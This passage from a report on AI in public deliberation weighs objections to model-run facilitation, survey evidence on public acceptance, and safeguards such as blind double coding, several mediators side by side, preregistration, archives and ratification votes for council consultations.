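Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a related criticism of the Habermas Machine in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He imagines people in separate pods developing policy by exchanging text with the machine, and argues that this would not be deliberation at all. In his view, participants come to understand what their opponents value through the friction of dealing with other people, so a system that removes this friction removes much of the point of deliberating. He notes that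 the experiments measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to respect or trust one another.

*Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) describes a civic association near Amsterdam that reached a similar conclusion after trying Polis. On this platform, people vote on one another's short statements, and software groups the voters by their voting patterns. Polis then picks out the statements that each group supported most and labels them "consensus". The association's leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, told Connor that he could see no substantive connection between the statements, and that consensus requires physical discussion. The association gave up Polis after one trial. Connor calls the results of such systems "illusions of consensus", but found no other public criticism like de la Rive Box's. Polis does not currently use language models, though its developers have experimented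 with them.

Both objections would stand even if every vendor's model gave the same faultless summary on every run. The shopkeeper would still have no human listener, and the people in the pods would still not have met. An assembly with human facilitators meets both objections, even if other facilitators would have led it to a different result. The objections are therefore not about reproducibility, and a critic cannot use them as evidence of model dependence.

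The defender can't dismiss these objections by saying that people have the same fault, because a human facilitator does listen. The objections count against the last premise of the defender's reply, that only the size of a model's influence can make it worse than a person's.

These arguments are most persuasive when a model replaces the facilitator at a table or the conversation itself. They are weaker when a model codes 4,000 written comments. Consult's reviewers typically spent 19 seconds on a response, which allows little listening, and an official who reads only a sample doesn't listen to the other residents at all.

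Conversation among participants can also limit the harm from model dependence. People who have reached an agreement by talking know roughly what they agreed, and can reject a report that gets it wrong. If their agreement exists only in a statement that a model wrote, they have nothing to check it against, and another model's statement might represent their consensus just as well. Sætra adds that people may examine a statement less critically if they assume a machine is neutral. They would also be less likely to ask what a different machine would have written.

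### What people say they would accept

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, measured how the prospect of AI facilitation affects people's interest in taking part. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany, with quotas for age, gender, region and education to make the sample resemble the population. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, chosen at random from a list of twelve that included summarising contributions, checking facts and flagging disruptive behaviour. AI did the task in three of these descriptions, also chosen at random, and people did it in the other three.

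When people facilitated, 47.4% of answers about interest in taking part were above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 40.0% when AI did. The share expecting good deliberation, measured by questions about fairness, trust and whether people would get a hearing, was 56.9% with human facilitators and 47.5% with AI. Both differences were about 0.3 points on the original seven-point scales. They are small, at 0.15 of a standard deviation for interest and 0.22 for expected quality, but with so many answers they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

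The penalty depended on what people thought of AI, but their attitudes to technology in general made no detectable difference. The estimated drop in interest was about 0.47 points for someone one standard deviation more worried than average about the risks of AI, and about 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation less worried than average.

A drop of this size would not necessarily leave an organiser short of volunteers. If announcing AI facilitation had reduced replies to Climate Assembly UK's invitation in the same proportion as in the German survey, the assembly would still have had about 1,475 volunteers for its 110 places. The bigger concern is that people wary of AI would be more likely to stay away. An assembly could match the population in age and education and still include too few of them, which would be awkward if it were discussing AI. Even unfounded distrust can therefore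 affect the result.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also asked 761 people who had shown little or no interest in at least one AI-run task to explain why. Of these, 45% cited distrust or fear of AI, while only 13% raised the human-listener objection by saying they preferred dealing with people. The researchers used a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to sort the answers into themes, so both percentages depend on its classifications.

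These results don't conflict with the finding by Parisi and colleagues that participants preferred an AI facilitator. Those participants had already agreed to join an experiment and had tried the facilitator, whereas the German respondents had only read about one. The German survey was also designed to include people who might never turn up. But it measured stated interest, and some people who say AI would put them off may come anyway.

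The descriptions did not mention that another model, or another moderator, might have produced a different result, so the survey doesn't show how people would react to learning that the result depends on the model. Testing that would take four versions of each description, with either an AI or a human mediator, and with or without a sentence explaining that a different mediator could have reached a different result. Warning people only about the model would be unfair, because they might assume that human moderators don't vary. An equal drop in acceptance for both would suggest that people object to results depending on any mediator, while a drop only for AI would suggest that they accept this dependence when the mediator is human.

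## Choosing safeguards that fit the problem found

An organiser has to know which fault she has found before she chooses a safeguard. An exact rerun can confirm that nobody edited the council's list of themes, but it can't restore a concern that the model overlooked. Similarly, a miscount would remain after participants voted to approve a recommendation, even though the vote can make the recommendation their own.

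| Fault | Safeguard | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list changes with the mediator | Blind double coding, several models, co-facilitators | Staff time | All of them miss the same thing |
| The organiser picks the run she likes | A public plan before comments arrive | Less freedom to fix a bad prompt | She registers several plans |
| Nobody can repeat the run | An archive with a runnable open-weight model | Storage, hardware, privacy | It repeats the original error |
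| The same error recurs everywhere | Rotating vendors, some human processes | Figures are harder to compare over time | Vendors share errors |
| Nobody answers for the text | A named signatory, source links, a right to object | Staff time, privacy | The signatory has no power to change anything |
| Participants don't recognise the text | Ratification | Another session | They approve whatever they get |

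Several of these safeguards come from assemblies run entirely by people. One is to have the members, rather than a rapporteur, write the recommendations. Shared Future's *Climate Assemblies and Juries* (2020) describes this practice in groups of 20 to 150 members, with a panel of stakeholders checking that the process is balanced. MosaicLab's *Deliberation Dictionary* (2022) describes it in Australian citizens' juries, which usually have 30 to 60 members. But 4,000 people who each sent in a comment can't write a text together, so the council needs a different safeguard.

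### A second reader who hasn't seen the first answer

When two people code the same comments blind, their labels will reveal differences that a single list hides. The annotator in the study of food-shop comments coded blind first, and in 12 of her 21 later revisions she switched to a theme that a model had already suggested. Some of these changes were probably improvements. Najera and colleagues report that on one comment, a quotation the model picked out showed her that her label had been too narrow. It therefore makes sense to save the blind labels before showing coders the model's work, and to save their revisions as well. Researchers can use the blind labels to measure agreement, while the revised ones may be better for the published report.

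Resolving the disagreements takes time. When DSIT had two policy advisers label responses from a consultation they had both worked on, the advisers agreed on the themes 62% of the time. At that rate, a third person would have to settle about 380 of every 1,000 responses, although many of the mismatches would be partial.

Double coding doesn't have to cover every response. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Analyses that used just 100 human labels reported a non-existent effect about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for analyses that mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections reduced these false alarms but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A council that wants to announce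 that renters mention flooding more often than owners should check the claim on a sample of responses that people have coded blind. Finding no difference in the sample would prove little, because 100 labels can easily miss a real one.

Baumann et al. also found no relation between how much people agreed on a task and how often the models' labels led to wrong conclusions, so a council can't save money by checking only the themes people find difficult.

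A co-facilitator can act as the equivalent of a second coder for a table discussion, for example by noticing that her colleague keeps passing over the same member. Paying for one at every table would add to the cost of meetings, which are already the largest item in Involve's sample budget. Moving facilitators between tables is cheaper, and it means that no group spends the whole assembly with one person's habits. Neither arrangement helps with a habit that all the facilitators learned on the same course.

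### Five mediators and 1,000 responses

In an invented example of several mediators working side by side, the council draws 1,000 of its 4,000 responses at random. Three models from different vendors and two human coders each draft a list of themes and count the responses under each one, without seeing anyone else's work. Another official, who doesn't know where each list came from, decides which labels mean the same thing.

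| Theme | Model A | Model B | Model C | Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 212 | 190 | 231 | 205 | 188 | 5 |
| School places | 160 | 171 | 149 | 158 | 166 | 5 |
| Flooding | 118 | 64 | 131 | 122 | 97 | 5 |
| Affordable rents | 88 | – | 71 | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Building noise | 41 | 38 | – | – | 33 | 3 |
| Step-free footpath | – | – | – | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| Community character | – | 57 | – | – | – | 1 |

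All five mediators identified parking, school places and flooding as themes, in that order, so the council can report the themes and their order as findings. The share of responses that mentioned flooding is less certain. The council should report it as between 6% and 13%, and publish the whole table so that residents can see how the results varied by mediator.

Readers go back to the two themes that three or four mediators found and check the responses that some mediators counted and others didn't. They find that model B had put most of the comments about rents under "community character". Model C and the first coder had merged building noise with parking, because the same residents complained about contractors' vans. Rents and building noise are both real concerns, and the readers restore them.

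Themes found by only one or two mediators need the most care, because they can include both the worst labels and the best. "Community character" disappears once the readers have reassigned its comments. The footpath matters to a few wheelchair users, and both human mediators noticed it, but all three models missed it, so a majority vote among the five would have deleted it. Since models share many of their errors, agreement among three models is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent readers, and the council should consider who found a theme as well as how many did. If the readers can't settle what a comment meant, the council can ask the person who wrote it.

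Requiring all five mediators to agree is strict. If each mediator independently has a 90% chance of finding a real theme, all five will find it only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and exactly three or four will find it 40% of the time. Many real concerns won't get full agreement, which is why the council sends them to readers instead of dropping them. A theme that all five miss won't appear in the table at all. Each extra mediator makes the rule stricter, so the council has to set the number beforehand. At a minute per response, the two coders need about 33 hours between them, not counting the time to match labels or reread comments.

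The council needs a rule for when to stop seeking a recommendation from the mediators. Suppose it also asks each mediator what residents recommend, and four outputs support building with better drainage while the fifth supports postponement. The council should then stop and publish no recommendation in residents' name. It may correct an obvious processing fault, such as a skipped file, and rerun the affected mediator once, but it may not keep adding mediators until one side wins. It should put both versions to the participants. If it can't reach them, it should publish both and present whatever it decides as its own decision.

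Jurors have votes because they are the people deliberating. Neither a model nor a hired coder has that standing, so a four-out-of-five result from them isn't decisive, even though it meets the 80% majority that newDemocracy's *What is a Citizens’ Jury?* recommends for a jury's final decision.

### Committing before the comments arrive

None of this stops an organiser from trying several models in private and publishing the result she prefers. Baumann and his co-authors show that, by choosing among their models and a handful of reworded prompts, a researcher could have produced a false finding for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed, and reversed 68.3% of the real effects. They add that it is almost impossible to tell a manipulated analysis from an honest one afterwards.

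The remedy is preregistration, which scientists developed for human studies. They publish a dated plan before collecting data so they can't adjust the method to suit the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) adapts the plan to language models by including the exact model identifier, the settings, the full prompt and the date of access. The checklist in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) adds the number of prompts and runs, the rule for combining them, the triggers for human review and what to do if the provider changes the version.

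Public bodies don't always record this much. The "model version" entry in DSIT's record for Consult gives the version of the interface that connects the tool to GPT-4o. This doesn't identify which of the successive models sold as GPT-4o the tool used.

A plan made after the comments have been collected offers little protection, since the organiser could already have run the model on them privately. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers register the prompt, the settings and a rule for which models qualify, then use the first qualifying model released afterwards, so that nobody can have tried it beforehand.

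Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, all of which the researchers assumed came from people. In the second, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, with the second day lower about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and counted a result as false if it was at least three percentage points above the truth. When a combination produced a false result on one model, it did not produce one on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries, or about 73% of the time.

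Of the 184 valid diary results, 44 (24%) were false by this definition. A combination that had already worked on one model worked on the next in 27% of cases, so choosing a successful combination in advance gained the researcher almost nothing, which is the method's purpose. But the remaining false results show that a committed plan can still give a wrong answer.

The median wait for a new model was about ten days, a delay most councils could accept. A council that plans ahead can avoid the wait by publishing its model, prompt and number of runs on the day it invites comments. Because residents haven't commented yet, it can't have tuned those choices to their replies.

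An organiser can still cheat by secretly registering many plans and revealing the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that one registration site blocks near-duplicates and another makes plans public after a delay. A council can avoid suspicion by putting its only plan on the consultation page. If the prompt then turns out to be bad, the council should be free to change it, but it should publish the lists from both prompts. Committing to a plan stops the organiser from choosing after seeing the results, but the result still depends just as much on the model named in the plan.

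### Storing more than the instructions

To guarantee that others can repeat the run, the council has to store an open-weight model and everything needed to run it, since a detailed plan is not enough. The archive should also hold every output, including the discarded ones.

A council that prefers a hosted model for its quality can include a stored open-weight model among its side-by-side mediators in every consultation, as a fixed reference. If the flooding count doubles with the hosted model but stays about the same with the stored one, the vendor has probably changed something.

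Archives also hold what residents wrote about their health or their neighbours. Removing names changes the input, so a redacted copy may not reproduce the published list. The council can publish the redacted comments and keep the originals sealed for an auditor. For a consultation with 200 replies, this may be too much effort. Manual coding can be cheaper and more efficient for small projects, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026).

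### Changing vendors and keeping some work human

An archive preserves an error that recurs in every consultation but does not correct it. Rotating vendors limits how long any one model's quirks last, but does not remove errors that vendors share. Rotation also makes it harder to compare one year with the next, unless the council runs the outgoing and incoming models on the same comments at each switch.

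Blind human coding is a better check on an error that all the models share, and a government could repeat it every year on 25 consultations chosen at random. Suppose the differences between the coders' figures and the model's have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The average difference over 25 consultations then has a standard error of 5/√25, or 1 point, so a shared bias of 2 points would just be detectable.

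The lottery matters because departments might otherwise assign only the awkward cases to people. People Powered's *Using AI after a participatory process finishes* recommends more human review for sensitive or local engagements. This sensibly protects those residents, but the engagements reviewed aren't a representative sample for estimating the model's errors in others.

To check AI facilitation, a government needs some assemblies that humans facilitate from start to finish. If it randomly assigns assemblies to human or AI facilitators, it can compare their results over several years. Doing so also keeps human facilitators in practice in case a vendor withdraws its model.

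### Someone to answer, and a way to object

DSIT's record lists the director of the Incubator for AI as Consult's senior responsible owner. According to the record, the tool has no appeals process because it makes no decisions, and each department handles complaints about consultation responses. That is true of the tool, but a resident whose concern is missing from a report still wants someone to put it back. The signatory should therefore be a named official on that consultation with the time and authority to delay publication. Otherwise, residents would know whom to blame for an omission, but she could not get it fixed before the report came out.

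Links between contributions and the result would let her check how the contributions were used. France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE) made such links by hand for one of its resolutions. It published a grid that marks each participant's proposal as fully included, partly included or not included, with an explanation and a page number. AI could extend this to thousands of comments, but People Powered reports that few platforms let participants trace their own contributions, and that many show their AI summaries only to organisers.

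Links from each claim back to its sources reveal claims that nobody made, but not omissions, because a missing concern has no claim to link from. The French grid links in the other direction, starting from the proposals, so it also shows what was left out.

In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes links in both directions between comments and clauses. To check whether a comment influenced a clause, the system deletes the comment, generates the clause again and compares the two versions. The test is clever but has two weaknesses. The clause may change by chance, so the system also has to regenerate it several times with nothing deleted to measure how much it varies. And if ten residents made the same point, deleting one comment may change nothing, so each of the ten would seem to have had no influence.

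Under the same proposal, each participant can normally challenge up to three clauses per round and should get an answer within four hours. If a fifth of active participants object, the organisers have to reconsider. Zaghouani estimates that 500 participants would require $8 of computing and half an hour of facilitator review, while 50,000 would require $800 and more than a day. Half an hour seems optimistic, because if one in ten of the 500 participants files a single challenge, the facilitator has 36 seconds for each.

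Nobody has tested the system yet, and Zaghouani acknowledges several risks. Detailed links may discourage people from speaking candidly, and people with more time and digital skill may file most of the challenges. Institutions may also display the links and ignore the objections. An older practice avoids some of these problems. According to newDemocracy, a jury's report can note minority views, so a member who loses the argument can still record her objection.

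### What a vote of approval can prove

One could argue that ratification makes all the other safeguards unnecessary. On this view, a text that participants have read, amended and voted for gets its authority from their agreement, so it doesn't matter that another model would have drafted it differently. Similarly, two people who sign a contract are bound by it even though another lawyer would have chosen other terms.

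This argument is strong for recommendations. A recommendation commits the group to a position, which the group can adopt no matter who drafted it. The argument fails for factual claims, because a vote can't make it true that flooding was residents' most common concern.

France's national climate assembly shows how much a vote can establish, even with human facilitators. According to the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021), 150 members took part in the final vote on its report on 21 June 2020. Nine cast blank votes, and 95% of the other 141 voted yes. *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly* (Baumann, 2020) lists the votes on the separate blocks of proposals. Most blocks passed with more than 85%, and one block of 13 measures against urban sprawl got 99%.

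Such majorities don't mean that members approved everything without thinking. They had worked on the proposals themselves, and a plan to cut the motorway speed limit to 110 km/h, which they voted on separately, got only 59.7%. But the 99% doesn't show whether any of the 13 measures would have had much less support on its own. If the speed limit had been part of a larger transport package, it might have passed easily. Whoever groups the proposals, whether a person or a model, can therefore affect the outcome.

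A high vote also doesn't show that members preferred this version, since they might have given 95% to a different draft as well. An unofficial copy of the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat's *Reglement des votes CCC* describes a vote between proposed constitutional amendments that changed the same article for the same purpose, followed by a separate vote on adoption. Organisers could do the same with drafts from different mediators, without telling participants who or what wrote each one. If most participants clearly prefer one draft, the choice of mediator mattered and they have now made it themselves. If they are evenly split and would accept either, the difference is probably harmless to them.

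Omissions are harder to catch through ratification, because members see only what the drafts contain. In the Buenos Aires experiment, people noticed 40% of the reversals in answers they had just given. If members notice missing points of their own equally often, and independently of one another, an omission would go unnoticed about 8% of the time when five members had raised the point (0.6⁵), but 60% of the time when only one had. Ratification therefore gives the least protection to the people whose points are most likely to be omitted. It would help to ask members, before they see the draft, to write down the point they would least like to lose.

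Giving members time to read would also help. CESE, which hosted the French assembly, scheduled the rereading of the final report for the day of the vote. Members of a regional convention in Bourgogne-Franche-Comté received a first version of the recommendations by email a few days before their session (Région Bourgogne-Franche-Comté, 2024).

The text can also change after the vote. The published French report is a corrected version dated January 2021, seven months after members adopted the original. The UK government's *Innovation in Democracy Programme workshop evidence pack* says that an assembly's final report usually comes out two or three weeks after its last day. Corrections may be trivial, but members approved only the text they saw. Organisers should publish a list of later changes and hold another vote on any substantive change.

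If an assembly's members amended the text, voted on its parts separately and could choose between drafts, their ratification can largely replace repeatability for the recommendations. It can't replace repeatability for people who only sent comments, because a hundred members can approve a summary of 4,000 comments without having read any of them, and they have no authority to declare it faithful to what other people wrote.

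The council could pick 200 commenters at random, ask each one whether the summary includes the point they made, and follow up with those who don't reply. It would learn more this way than by emailing the summary to everyone who commented, because those replies would come only from people who cared enough to answer. If 150 of the 200 answer and 30 say their point is missing, the council has a rough estimate of how much the summary leaves out and can reread those 30 comments.
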